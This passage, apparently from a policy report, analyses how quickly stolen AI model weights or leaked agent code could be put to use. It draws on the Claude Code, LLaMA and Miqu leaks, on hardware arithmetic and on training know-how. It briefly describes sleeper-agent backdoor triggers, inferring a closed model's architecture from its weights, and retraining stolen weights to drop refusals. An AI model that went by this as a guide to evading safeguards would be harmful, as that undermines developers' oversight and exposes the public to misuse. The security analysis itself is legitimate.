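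This doesn't prove that Hytera couldn't write a radio's software from scratch. The same expert testified that starting over would have meant discarding a great deal of valuable code that Hytera had written itself, and a company trying to keep its products on sale had good reason to avoid that. But Norgle had found in January 2021 that Hytera had still not developed a comparable radio without Motorola's secrets. Hytera had evidently not built an independent replacement despite maintaining and extending the code for more than ten years.

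The H-Series also shows how long stolen code can stay useful. Hytera's engineers took Motorola's files in 2008, and the company was launching products based on them 13 years later. Two-way radios have to remain compatible with a shared standard, which gives their makers a reason to keep old code. Stolen code would lose its value sooner if its owner rewrote the product every few months.

### The Claude Code leak

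On 31 March 2026, the AI developer Anthropic was found to have accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a tool that programmers use to write and edit software with the company's Claude models. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* that the leak exposed around 500,000 lines of code in about 1,900 files. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging a release and said that the leak had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials.

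Claude Code is agent software, the program around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions to carry out tasks. Users could already run it on their computers, but Anthropic had scrambled the code to make it hard to read. Version 2.1.88 included a file that could be used to unscramble the code, according to *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Outsiders could then read and change the program as well as run it.

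An intern at a blockchain company announced the discovery of Claude Code's leaked source code by 4:23 a.m. New York time, and copies spread across the code-sharing site GitHub within hours, according to VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* (2026). *Inside Claude Code* reports that people had made more than 40,000 copies there before Anthropic got the code removed. Within days, developers were rewriting it in other programming languages to avoid copyright claims, and Anthropic had sent more than 8,000 takedown requests. These last two details are less certain because they come from a personal website, pete-builds (2026).

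The program met all three conditions for quick use: it ran as taken, needed only an ordinary computer, and was written in a language that thousands of programmers could read. They needed no help from an Anthropic engineer to start rewriting it, so this case is a better test than Sinovel or Hytera of what people can do with the files alone.

But making a copy takes one click, and a translation into another language may add nothing to what the program can do. The leak's benefit to Anthropic's competitors is harder to establish. On the day of the leak, Nolan wrote that a competitor might work out how the software operated and use this to improve its own products. A company that did so would have little reason to announce it. An early version of Claude Code had leaked in the same way in February 2025, and the tool still became perhaps Anthropic's most popular product.

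One reason may be that the most valuable part was missing both times. Some of Claude Code's abilities come from the agent software, which, for example, gives the model access to other programs. The rest come from the model, whose weights were not in the March 2026 leak. Anyone running a copy of the code still has to pay Anthropic for access to Claude or connect the software to a different model, and the quality of the work then depends heavily on that model.

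## Whether stolen model weights run without further know-how

The leak of Claude Code gave outsiders the program around the model but not the model. Weights are the opposite case, and many people who worry about AI security think the usual doubts about stolen technology don't apply to them. Their argument has three premises:

1. The capability is in the file. Whoever has the weights has what the training produced.
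2. Running the file does not require understanding how its developer made it.
3. The skills that running it does require are common.

If all three hold, an organisation with suitable computers can use a stolen model soon after getting it, however badly it absorbs other technology.

The American research organisation RAND set out the original case for protecting weights in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024). It concentrated on weights because they combine the results of the computing, training data and better methods that make AI development expensive. It cites estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival would need the same computing, data and methods to reproduce the weights. For someone who already has the weights, RAND lists "only two prerequisites", the model's architecture and the computing needed for inference. It put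 the cost of inference at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. At that price, 100,000 words of output, about the length of a novel, would cost less than 70 cents.

Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House select committee on China, went further in letters dated 30 September 2026 to the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He warned that China could wipe out the American lead in AI with a click by stealing the weights of one advanced model. Alper reported for Reuters, in *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, that Khanna also asked the companies about all known attempts to gain illegal access to their weights.

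Alper also wrote that few cases of stolen weights are known. Nobody has publicly traced a stolen frontier model to a thief's data centre and established how long the thief took to use it, whereas the courts established this for Motorola's source code. The evidence for the three premises is therefore indirect and comes from two leaks and from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download.

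### How much of the capability is in the file

Two computers that perform the same calculation with the same weights on the same text will give each possible next token almost exactly the same probability, whoever owns them. The developer's data, failed experiments and engineering judgement affected those probabilities only through the weights, which the thief has.

The knowledge behind a stealth fighter is spread over thousands of engineers and many companies. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's follow-up to its 2024 report, distinguishes model weights from ideas about how to build models. Weights are discrete files that a developer can keep on a few secured servers, whereas the ideas, like knowledge of the fighter, are scattered across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A single theft can therefore take a whole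 model but would rarely take everything its developer knows about making models.

The premise is less accurate for the product that customers use. A commercial AI service may also include agent software, a search engine and smaller models that screen requests. Someone with only the weights would have to replace any of these that a task required, though answering questions or writing short programs may require none of them.

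### What inference needs

To run a language model, an organisation needs five things:

- **The weights.**
- **A description of the architecture**, meaning how the computer should combine the weights with the input. In the toy model with a single weight of 5, the rule was to multiply. A thief who had the 5 but thought the rule was to add would turn an input of 2 into 7 instead of 10.
- **The tokenizer**, which splits text into tokens and gives each one a number. The model works only with these numbers, so text that has gone through the wrong tokenizer is nonsense to it.
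- **Inference code**, the program that runs the model.
- **Enough accelerator memory** to hold the weights, with some left over for the conversation in progress.

RAND's two prerequisites don't include the tokenizer or the inference code. Anyone can download both for a published model. In December 2025, the French AI developer Mistral released Mistral Large 3, which has 675 billion parameters, or weights. vLLM's *Mistral-Large-3 Instruct Usage Guide* explains how to install vLLM, a free inference program, and gives a single command that starts the model on a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 accelerators.

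Memory is the easiest requirement to calculate:

memory in bytes = number of weights × bits per weight ÷ 8

Developers often train a model with 16 bits per weight, then round the weights to 8 or 4 bits to save space. Rounding loses some precision, but careful rounding to 8 bits usually makes little difference to the model's answers.

Mistral Large 4 is a good example because it has about a trillion weights, which keeps the arithmetic simple. Mistral released the weights on 29 October 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). An H200 has 141 GB of memory, so a server with eight of them has 1.13 TB.

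| Bits per weight | Memory for one trillion weights | Eight-accelerator servers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | Two, nearly full |
| 8 | 1 TB | One, nearly full |
| 4 | 0.5 TB | One, about half full |

In practice the fit is tighter, because inference software can't use all of a GPU's memory. ApX's *Mistral Large 3*, a page of hardware estimates, counts about 90 per cent of an H200's memory as usable. That gives 1.015 TB per server, so the 8-bit version would leave only about 15 GB for users' conversations. If the model has even 2 per cent more than a trillion weights, it wouldn't fit.

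The 4-bit version is also larger than the formula suggests, at about 610 GB according to Lautier's *Mistral Large 4*. Compressed formats store scaling factors as well as weights, and they usually keep some of the weights at higher precision. Lautier reports that Mistral asks for four of Nvidia's newer B200 or B300 accelerators to run it.

The model uses only about 52 billion of its weights for any one token. According to news.at's *Mistral Large 4*, the model has 128 groups of weights, called experts, and each step of the calculation uses four of them plus one that is always active. This greatly reduces the computation needed, but it doesn't reduce the memory needed in the same way, because the next token may use different experts and the server has to have them ready.

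Someone with less equipment can compress the model further. Lautier mentions versions from Unsloth, a company that specialises in shrinking models. These take up 302 to 378 GB at 2 bits per weight and 233 GB at 1 bit, so a desktop computer with 512 GB of memory could hold any of them. But nobody had published a measurement of how much ability the model loses at these sizes, and the loss may be considerable.

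A government or a large company can easily get one or two servers, since cloud providers rent them by the hour, but serving millions of people takes far more.

### Two leaks

RAND counted "at least one known case (and arguably two)" in which one of the best models of its time had leaked permanently. The first was LLaMA, which Meta announced on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion weights. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone posted a link that let anyone download them.

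A week later, on 10 March, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, a free program that ran the smallest LLaMA model on an ordinary laptop. At 4 bits each, the model's 7 billion weights take up only about 3.5 GB. Gerganov had not worked on LLaMA, and users of his program did not need to know how Meta had trained the model.

Modified versions appeared almost as fast. LLaMA was a base model, which continues a text but is poor at following instructions. On 13 March researchers at Stanford University announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that they had spent less than $600 training further on 52,000 examples of instructions and answers. Stanford could get the weights from Meta lawfully, so Alpaca did not depend on the leak. But within days a programmer published a way to do much the same on a single gaming graphics card, and anyone with the leaked weights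 could use this method.

The cheap version used low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of new ones beside them. This takes much less memory. One of the grids of weights in the smallest LLaMA model has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or 16.8 million weights. LoRA adds two narrow grids, for example one of 4,096 by 8 and one of 8 by 4,096. Multiplying them gives a correction for every weight in the large grid, but together they contain only 65,536 weights, or 0.4 per cent as many.

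Machine code is hard to change because people can barely read it. Weights are even harder to read, but people can change a model's behavior without reading them by training it further, because the training program computes the corrections from examples.

The second leak involved a Mistral model with 70 billion weights. On 28 January 2024 an anonymous user posted it under the name Miqu on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models. Three days later Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked it. The file was in the format that llama.cpp uses, so people whose computers had enough memory could run it the same day. Within days, a user had converted it into a 16-bit format better suited to further training, though this didn't restore the precision lost in compression. Other modified versions followed in February. RAND's "arguably" is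 reasonable, since Mensch called Miqu an old model, though it did well on some tests.

Both leaks show that people could run the weights without any of the developer's training know-how. They are weaker evidence about how hard it is to run an unfamiliar model, because the people who downloaded these models had to work out almost nothing themselves. Meta had already published LLaMA's inference code and a paper describing its architecture. Mistral had built Miqu by further training Llama 2, the published successor to LLaMA, so existing software could run it.

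### How common the skills are

Since 2025 companies have routinely run very large models that other companies developed. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of R1, a model with 671 billion parameters that was one of the best in the world. Microsoft was offering R1 to its cloud customers by 29 January. On 18 February, 29 days after the weights were published, the American search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version it had trained further to answer questions on subjects the Chinese government censors.

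Anysphere, the American company that makes the programming tool Cursor, made a larger change in 2026. Its coding model Composer 2, launched on 19 March, turned out to have started from Kimi K2.5, a model with about a trillion weights that Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, had released on 27 January. A Cursor executive said that about three quarters of the computing behind the final model had gone into Cursor's own training. Anysphere had trained coding models before, so this shows how quickly an experienced company can build on someone else's weights, and a beginner would presumably have taken longer.

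The users also include companies whose main business isn't developing AI models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, found that companies across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models, often in ways that are hard to track. The report focuses on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory (Smalley (2026), *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, told a congressional commission that major American companies choose Chinese models because they can run them on their own servers instead of sending sensitive data to an American AI developer (Lohn (2026), *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*).

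The fact that so many companies use published models is good evidence that running one takes no rare talent. It doesn't show that every user has the skill, because a company can pay a cloud provider to run the model. A thief who wanted to keep a stolen model secret would probably have to employ their own engineers to run it. Such engineers are much easier to find than people who can train a frontier model, since every provider that hosts open-weight models needs some.

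How quickly a company offers a model is also an imperfect measure of its skill. Cloud companies often get a model before its public release so that they can offer it on the first day. Lautier describes Microsoft as the first cloud provider to offer Mistral Large 4, but Microsoft may have been preparing for weeks. Much of the work needed to run R1 was already done because DeepSeek had published a model with the same architecture in December 2024.

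Running a model well is harder than getting it to run. In 2025 Moonshot tested commercial providers that were hosting its earlier Kimi K2 model using published instructions. With some of them, the model made many more errors when it tried to use outside tools than it did on Moonshot's own service. Compressing a model too much, or making small mistakes in how text is presented to it, can lower the quality of its answers, which may still read fluently enough that nobody notices the problem at first.

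### A model that comes without instructions

A thief would usually be after a closed model, such as one of OpenAI's or Anthropic's, whose weights are private. Published models tend to be easier to run, because their developers want people to use them. Red Hat's *About Mistral 3 large language models* describes Mistral's models as fully compatible with the standard version of vLLM. Someone had to write the code that makes them compatible, and a thief would have to do that work for a stolen model. A closed model might also have an undocumented architecture, an unusual file format and inference code written for one kind of chip.

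Even published models can be difficult to use. When Mistral released Mistral Large 3, it hadn't had time to add the model to Transformers, a widely used software library, and asked outside programmers to do it. It also warned that the model could be hard to run efficiently at scale or with limited resources.

The amount of extra work depends on what is missing. The architecture is probably the easiest gap to fill. RAND suggests that someone might infer it from the structure of the weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that weights can reveal some of the methods used to create or improve them. A weights file normally stores the numbers in labelled grids. If one grid has 200,000 rows and 8,000 columns, the model probably has a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens and represents each with 8,000 numbers. If a set of similar grids repeats 90 times, the model probably has 90 layers.

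The sizes of the grids don't reveal everything. They may not show, for instance, how many experts the model uses for each token or exactly how it keeps track of word order. But there are only a few common ways of doing most of these things, and published research describes them.

Testing a guess is also quick. Engineers can give the model an ordinary paragraph and see whether it predicts the next words sensibly. If six details are unknown and each has three plausible answers, there are 729 combinations, and trying them all at one minute each would take about 12 hours. A factory copying a jet engine faces the same kind of search, but each test may take months and destroy an engine. The search for a model's missing details would be much harder if the design included an idea that nobody outside the company had thought of, because the right answer would not be among those the engineers tried.

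Mistral provided a partial test in December 2023, when it released its Mixtral 8x7B model by posting a bare download link. The download contained the weights, a tokenizer and a short settings file, but Mistral didn't publish its description of the model until three days later. By then outsiders, including engineers at the American company Fireworks AI, had got Mixtral running by adapting code written for LLaMA. Few open models used Mixtral's architecture at the time, but the settings file gave the outsiders important clues, and the rest of the design was close to that of Mistral's previous model.

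A missing tokenizer would be a bigger problem, because the thief would have no key for converting the model's numerical outputs into text. But the tokenizer is a small file that every computer running the model needs ready access to, so a thief who reached the weights might well find it too. Some developers also publish their tokenizers.

Lacking the developer's chip-specific code would mainly slow a thief down. The weights are numbers, and any accelerator with enough memory can do the arithmetic. Anthropic has said that it runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Nvidia, Google and Amazon. Each kind needs different code to make the calculation fast. A thief whose code ran at a fifth of the developer's speed would need roughly five times as many accelerators for the same output. This would matter a great deal to a company with millions of customers but much less to an intelligence agency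 with a few hundred users.

Engineers who already run large open-weight models would probably need days or weeks to get correct answers from an undocumented file if the model's design is fairly conventional. They could need months to make it run fast on different chips or to work out a truly new architecture. These are estimates, because no public case has tested them. Even months is short compared with the 30 years China spent developing the WS-15 engine, and the thief's engineers would not have to learn how to train a model first.

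The least predictable part of getting stolen weights to run may be telling whether they are running correctly. In August and September 2025, three faults in Anthropic's own systems made some of Claude's answers worse, and a few replies to English questions contained stray Thai or Chinese characters. Anthropic's engineers had the documentation and the original code, and still needed weeks to find all the causes. A thief running a model that is also on sale to the public can compare its answers with the public version's, but this isn't possible with an unreleased model. Lohn gave Anthropic's Mythos as an example in April 2026, and thought it was more attractive to steal because outsiders could not try it. A thief who stole Mythos and introduced a subtle error while getting it to run might conclude that it was less capable than it was.

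## What a thief still lacks once the weights run

Engineers who get a stolen model to answer correctly have one working copy, perhaps on one or two servers. The model's developer runs thousands of copies at once, connects them to other programs, and is already training a successor. The engineers' employer also has to find a worthwhile use for the model's answers. How much these disadvantages matter depends largely on whether the employer is a small intelligence unit or a country that wants the model in every office.

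### Enough chips for every user

In early 2025 DeepSeek published figures for one day of its own service, which Atlas Cloud's *Cross-Node Expert Parallelism* reproduces. Over 24 hours on 27 and 28 February, it ran its V3 and R1 models on an average of 226.75 servers, each with eight of Nvidia's H800 accelerators. The models processed 608 billion tokens of input and wrote 168 billion tokens of output. Each answer appeared at 20 to 22 tokens a second. These figures are enough to work out how many answers a server could write at once:

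- A day has 86,400 seconds, so 168 billion tokens a day is about 1.94 million tokens a second.
- At 20 to 22 tokens a second each, that makes between 88,000 and 97,000 answers in progress, or streams.
- Spread over 226.75 servers, this comes to roughly 400 streams per server.

Suppose an intelligence unit has 50 staff, each running eight AI agents around the clock. The unit would need 400 streams, which is one server's share of DeepSeek's traffic. But R1 would not fit on one such server. An H800 has 80 GB of memory, according to *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025), so the server's eight H800s have 640 GB. R1's 671 billion weights take up 671 GB at one byte each.

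DeepSeek's efficiency also depended on scale. It processed incoming text on groups of four servers and generated answers on groups of 18, so that each accelerator held only a few of the model's experts and used them for many customers at once. One group of each kind makes 22 servers, or 176 accelerators. At DeepSeek's assumed rent of $2 an hour per accelerator, they would cost about $3.1 million a year. Most governments could afford that easily, and a unit that accepted lower efficiency could manage with fewer accelerators.

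Other engineers soon learned to serve the model about as well as DeepSeek did. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) reports that a team using free software on 12 servers reached 22,300 output tokens a second per server, compared with 14,800 on the servers DeepSeek used to generate answers. The team's test was easier because its inputs were 2,000 tokens long, while DeepSeek's models were working with about 5,000 tokens of text on average. The team could also read DeepSeek's account of its methods, but a thief might have no such account for a closed model.

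A whole country needs far more equipment. If 50 million office workers each had one stream open at once, they would need 125,000 servers with a million accelerators in total, more than 5,000 times as many as the intelligence unit needs.

DeepSeek published newer figures on 1 December 2026, for its V4.1 Flash model running on Huawei's Ascend 950DT accelerator. Lianhe Zaobao's *DeepSeek公开华为晶片推理数据 国产算力商业化提速* reports that users' requests averaged about 98,000 tokens and that answers appeared at 138 tokens a second, more than six times as fast as in 2025. DeepSeek did not say how many streams each accelerator handled. TMTPost's *硬件差 5.7 倍，实测只差 2.7 倍* estimates about 64, or about 500 for eight accelerators, by comparing this speed with DeepSeek's test charts. A larger model would probably manage fewer.

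The same charts compare Huawei's chip with Nvidia's B200, which American rules bar from export to China. TMTPost read these values from them:

| Streams per accelerator | Ascend 950DT, output tokens a second | B200, output tokens a second | Ascend as a share of B200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2,700 | 2,900 | 93% |
| 64 | 8,400 | 17,900 | 47% |
| 256 | 9,900 | 27,600 | 36% |

Huawei's chip does almost as well as the B200 when few people are using it, because a lightly loaded accelerator spends much of its time fetching data from memory, which leaves the B200's extra calculating power idle. DeepSeek ran the tests on 64 accelerators. Eight streams on each gives a total of 512, about what the intelligence unit needs, so Chinese chips would hardly slow the unit down. A company with millions of customers would need nearly three Huawei chips for every B200.

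These are DeepSeek's own measurements, and Faisal (2026) notes in *DeepSeek Open-Sources Production Inference Code for Huawei's Ascend 950* that nobody has independently reproduced the live figures. The results also took a great deal of engineering. According to TecnoAndroid's *Huawei Ascend 950DT*, DeepSeek raised the chip's output from 2,469 to about 6,800 tokens a second, at a similar speed per user, by improving the software and changing how it spread the model over the chips. A thief would have to do similar work for the stolen model. DeepSeek has published much of its code, but Faisal reports that the release leaves out the cache system and the load balancing.

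China's supply of accelerators is large but already in use. Baptista and Pan, in *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*, cite the research company IDC's count of 2.008 million accelerators shipped in China in the first half of 2026, including 678,000 from Nvidia and 572,000 from Huawei. IDC did not say whether it had counted smuggled chips. Such estimates are rough. In May, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported that Nvidia's chief executive put the company's share of the Chinese market at zero. The article also said that Huawei was aiming to make about 750,000 of its Ascend 950PR chips in 2026 and would probably still fall short of demand.

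That demand has grown fast. Fortune (2026) reports that China was processing 140 trillion tokens a day by the spring, up from 100 billion at the start of 2024. In 2025 DeepSeek handled about 3.4 billion tokens of input and output a day on each server. At that rate, 140 trillion would take about 41,000 servers, or more if the official figure counts only output. According to *How China overtook the US in AI token usage*, from the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics (SUFE), ByteDance's Doubao model accounted for over 120 trillion tokens, largely because of AI-generated video, so most of this demand was not office work. Shan and Patel (2026) write in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis* that DeepSeek "has models but cannot buy the compute it needs".

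A thief doesn't need new chips if it can run the stolen model on the ones that now run its own. A Chinese company that did this could serve about as many customers as before, with better answers, provided the stolen model needed no more computing power. It could also reduce the number of chips it needs by training a smaller model on the stolen model's outputs, as The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority* suggests. But theft doesn't provide the computing capacity to run as many copies as the victim's country can. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* cites a Federal Reserve estimate from October 2025 that the United States had about 74 per cent of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China 14 per cent. If both countries had the same model, the United States could still run roughly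 five times as many copies.

### The software around the model

When Claude Code's source leaked, outsiders got the agent software without the model. A thief who takes only weights has to supply the agent software, and the choice can change the results considerably. *TokenCast* (2026) ran the same models in two such programs, DeepSeek Harness and OpenHands. One of its tests was SWE-bench Verified, a set of problems from real software projects. The models solved these shares of the problems:

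| Model | DeepSeek Harness | OpenHands | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7% | 54.2% | +12.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.5% | 47.5% | +4.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 34.3% | 33.8% | −0.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 40.7% | 36.3% | −4.4 |

Neither program was better for every model. Someone who had stolen Claude Opus 4.6 and tried it only in DeepSeek Harness would have thought it slightly worse than Gemini 3.1 Pro, even though it was clearly the best of the four in OpenHands. Its better result also took more computing. The median run used about 471,000 tokens in OpenHands and 258,000 in DeepSeek Harness, so a thief short of accelerators might not be able to use OpenHands.

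The difference was smaller for the leading models on MMLU-Pro, which tests knowledge and reasoning with exam-style questions. GPT-5.4 scored 81.9 per cent in both programs, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 87.5 and 88.1 per cent. But two other models' scores differed by six and nine points, so agent software can affect results even when a model is only answering questions.

In cyber operations, agent software lets a model carry out an attack that takes many steps. A 2025 opinion piece in The Cipher Brief reports that several research teams had made models better at attacking networks by giving them specialised agent software. In one test, a model took more than 246 actions to break into a simulation of the network of Equifax, the American credit-reporting company that hackers breached in 2017. The article doesn't compare this with the same model's performance without the software.

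A thief can obtain most of this. OpenHands is free, and copies of Claude Code's source spread too widely for Anthropic to recover them all. People can also build agent software around someone else's model. Lohn told the congressional commission about a Chinese attacker who linked about twenty AI models from Anthropic, each with its own purpose, in a series of attacks on real victims. If a developer trained its model to work with its own agent software, the model could perform somewhat worse with a substitute until the thief adjusts the substitute or trains the model further.

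Tools and data can take longer to arrange, because an agent needs access to whatever its users want it to work on. An engineer's agent may need test results and permission to run simulations, and an intelligence analyst's agent may need intercepted messages. The developer doesn't have these things either, so a lawful customer must do the same work. An organisation that already uses domestic models as agents has done most of this work and may only have to substitute the stolen model. In a government as divided as the one Cheung and Lindsay described, the agent may never get the files it needs, for the same reason that analysts didn't.

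### How long the stolen model stays ahead

A stolen model stays as it was on the day of the theft, while its developer and the thief's own researchers keep improving theirs. Suppose a thief takes an American model on 1 January, three months before its release on 1 April. The thief's own best models trail released American models by four months, so they will match the stolen one on 1 August. The theft puts the thief ahead of where it would otherwise have been for at most seven months, less the time it takes to get the model into use:

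useful months = months before release + months of lag − months to deploy

With one month to deploy, the thief has 3 + 4 − 1 = 6 useful months. With three months, it has four.

Delay hurts the thief more than this suggests, because the stolen model is most valuable at the start. It is seven months ahead of the thief's own models in January but only about one month ahead by July. If the thief's models improve steadily, the lead averages 3.5 months over the seven months, for a total of 7 × 3.5 = 24.5. A thief who starts using the model a month late has an average lead of three months for six months, for a total of 18.

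| Time to deploy | Useful months | Share of the total advantage left |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 100% |
| 1 month | 6 | 73% |
| 3 months | 4 | 33% |
| 7 months | 0 | 0% |

A thief could realistically get a conventional model running in a few weeks, but making it run efficiently may take longer. Shan, Quilici and Chen (2026), in *DeepSeekV4 1.6T Day 0 to Day 43 Performance Over Time*, report a hundredfold improvement in performance within 26 days of DeepSeek V4's release. V4's weights were public, so engineers could work on it openly. A thief might take longer because of the need for secrecy, although a small unit could start using the model well before it ran efficiently.

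The formula leaves out what the thief makes with the model in those months. A flaw the model finds in widely used software may remain useful after the model is out of date. The Cipher Brief points out that an internal model designed to automate AI research could help Chinese developers build their next generation of models. That would shorten the lag, which is fixed in the formula. A thief who kept access to the developer's network could also steal the next model.

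Sceptics can reply that even the seven months overstate the gain, because the thief already has good models. If a free open-weight model completes 70 out of 100 tasks and the stolen one completes 80, the theft adds only ten. Lohn, who partly agrees, told the commission that China had limited motives to steal AI until recently, and that Chinese developers competed by offering free models good enough for many uses. A country that wants its models used as widely as possible gains little from a slightly better one that it can't openly offer.

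But Lohn thought the motives were changing, because the best models had begun to give a tactical advantage, especially in cybersecurity. In 2025 the American company XBow used AI to find more software vulnerabilities than any human on a ranking of people who report them for rewards. A small difference between models can matter here, because defenders may not know about a flaw that only the better model finds.

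Lohn's stronger argument was about Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release. Open-weight models are no substitute if they can't do what Mythos does, and Lohn concluded that if China wanted to know what the model was capable of, "they have to steal it". He added that the leading AI companies were even more attractive targets because they had thousands of newly discovered vulnerabilities that had not yet been fixed. A hacker could use a list of those flaws immediately.

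A spy might have been able to learn about Mythos without stealing its weights. Anthropic had given some outside organisations early access through a programme called Project Glasswing, and a spy in one of them might have been able to question the model. But nobody outside Anthropic could have used Mythos freely and in secret without the weights.

Withholding a model may also prolong the advantage calculated above, because the thief's own researchers can't test the model or train on its answers, which could slow their efforts to match it. If another American company releases an equally good model three months later, though, the advantage lasts about as long as in the original example. Even after a release, stolen weights have some advantages over a customer's account. The developer can't cut off the thief's access or see its requests, and the thief can retrain the model to answer requests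 that the public version refuses.

### Turning answers into results

A thief with working weights can skip most of absorption, the second of Lindsay and Cheung's steps, but still faces the third, application.

An army, agency or company may hesitate to rely on a stolen model's answers. Lohn gave several reasons Beijing distrusts foreign AI: a foreign supplier could cut off the service in a crisis, a model can carry its designers' view of the world, and its developer might have hidden a trigger that makes it misbehave in certain circumstances. The supplier can't cut off a model running on the thief's own servers, but the stolen weights would still contain any such views or trigger.

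Lohn cited research in which as few as 250 documents planted a trigger in a model. He also cited a report by the security company CrowdStrike that DeepSeek's model writes less secure code when told it is working for Tibetans or Uighurs. Such an effect could be unintentional. Testing can catch some bad behaviour, but it can't rule out a trigger that nobody thought to try. The Cipher Brief describes experimental "sleeper agent" models that appeared harmless in evaluations but misbehaved later.

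An agency can reduce the danger by using a stolen model only where its staff can check the answers, though this slows the work. The distrust isn't absolute either. According to The Cipher Brief, the Chinese military already uses American open-weight models, and it also buys domestic ones. Just Security's article cites dozens of procurement contracts for systems built on DeepSeek's models, documented by the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organisation. The article also cites a study of nearly 3,000 of the military's AI contracts by Lohn's centre at Georgetown, which found systematic routes from commercial laboratories into military use. The military therefore has suppliers who could install a better model, but the contracts don't show that the systems worked or that any officer made a better decision because of them.

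Cyber operations need the least additional work because the model's output is close to the finished product. A model can find a flaw in a program and write code to exploit it, and hackers can test the code on their own copy of the program within minutes. They already have targets and the means to reach them. An AI agent can also carry out some of the attack, so even application takes less skill than it used to.

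The Chinese attacker in Lohn's testimony used familiar tools and techniques. The AI helped by trying one approach after another, which is dangerous for victims who rely on several imperfect layers of defence. The attacker evidently didn't need to steal any weights. Stolen weights would mainly have removed the risk that Anthropic would notice the activity and close the accounts.

Still, Lohn thought in April 2026 that the boost to China's ability to break into networks was so far "more hypothetical than realized". The victim's country has had the same model for longer, so its defenders may find the same flaws. They then have to get repairs onto computers whose owners can't easily restart them, while attackers study each repair to learn what it fixed. Lohn said it was not yet clear whether attackers or defenders would benefit more. A hacking unit that breaks into more networks also brings home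 more documents, which someone then has to use. A model can translate and sort them, easing the overload that Lindsay described, but an open-weight model may do this well enough.

A model's output is much further from a finished weapon than from a working cyberattack. A model can suggest 100 alloys for a turbine blade as quickly as 100 ways of attacking a program. If each attack takes a minute to test, a hacker can try them all in less than two hours. If each alloy takes two weeks to cast and test, and the factory has one suitable furnace, trying them all takes almost four years. A better model might narrow the list to ten, which would reduce the work to about five months, but the factory would still need the furnace and people who can cast the blade.

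A weapon's software falls somewhere between these cases. A model can write flight-control code, and engineers can test it in a simulator the same day. But some faults may appear only in flight, as some did in the F/A-18, so the model would speed up programming more than it would speed up flight testing.

A stolen model is also unlikely to contain the unwritten knowledge of an engine maker or a toolmaker, because it was trained only on recorded material. Lohn gave the example of EUV lithography machines, which are hard to build even from stolen designs and take decades of engineers' experience to keep running. He expects this protection to weaken as companies write down more of what their staff know so that AI agents can use it. A thief could then steal some of that experience in the toolmaker's files, and the thief's engineers could use a model to search those files for the cause of a fault.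 The thief would still need Zeiss's mirrors for the machines, or a factory that could make equally good ones.

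## Stolen algorithms and training know-how

A thief who has a model's weights can run and adapt that model but still has to learn how to train the next one. An AI laboratory holds that knowledge in three forms.

An algorithmic insight fits in a sentence or a formula. The central idea of DeepSeek's R1, for example, is to give a model problems with checkable answers and reward it only when its answer is right. A recipe adds the details, such as which problems to use, how many answers the model should write for each, how far one round of training may change the model, and in what proportions to mix code, books and web pages. Operating skill is the ability to keep thousands of accelerators working on one calculation for weeks and to notice when it is going wrong.

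The four questions about stolen material have different answers for each:

| | Insight | Recipe | Operating skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it work as taken? | No, someone has to turn it into code and find the settings | Nearly, if the thief has the code and data and uses a similar model | No, except for the part that the laboratory has automated |
| What equipment does it need? | Accelerators for experiments, then for training | About as many accelerators as the original run | A large cluster, preferably of the same chips |
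| What skill does it need? | Researchers who can fill the gaps | Engineers who already train models | A team with practice |
| How soon does it lose its value? | When rivals discover or publish it, often within months | When the laboratory changes its models or methods, though parts last longer | Slowly, until the chips change |

One or two servers can run a model with a trillion weights, but training one takes thousands of accelerators, so a thief without them can do little with a stolen training recipe. A stolen insight can partly make up for a shortage of accelerators if it reduces the computing that training requires. If it halves the requirement, a laboratory with 10,000 accelerators can do what previously took 20,000. Chinese developers are short of accelerators, so such an insight could be worth more to them than to the American company that had it first.

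### From a published idea to a working method

When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it published the weights and a paper describing the method, but not the training code or data. Its competitors could all learn the method that day without stealing it. Their attempts to reproduce the result show how much work remained once they knew the method.

Within days, Jiayi Pan, a doctoral student at Berkeley, reported that he and his colleagues had used the method on a small scale, teaching a model with 3 billion weights to check its own work in a number puzzle. The computing cost less than $30.

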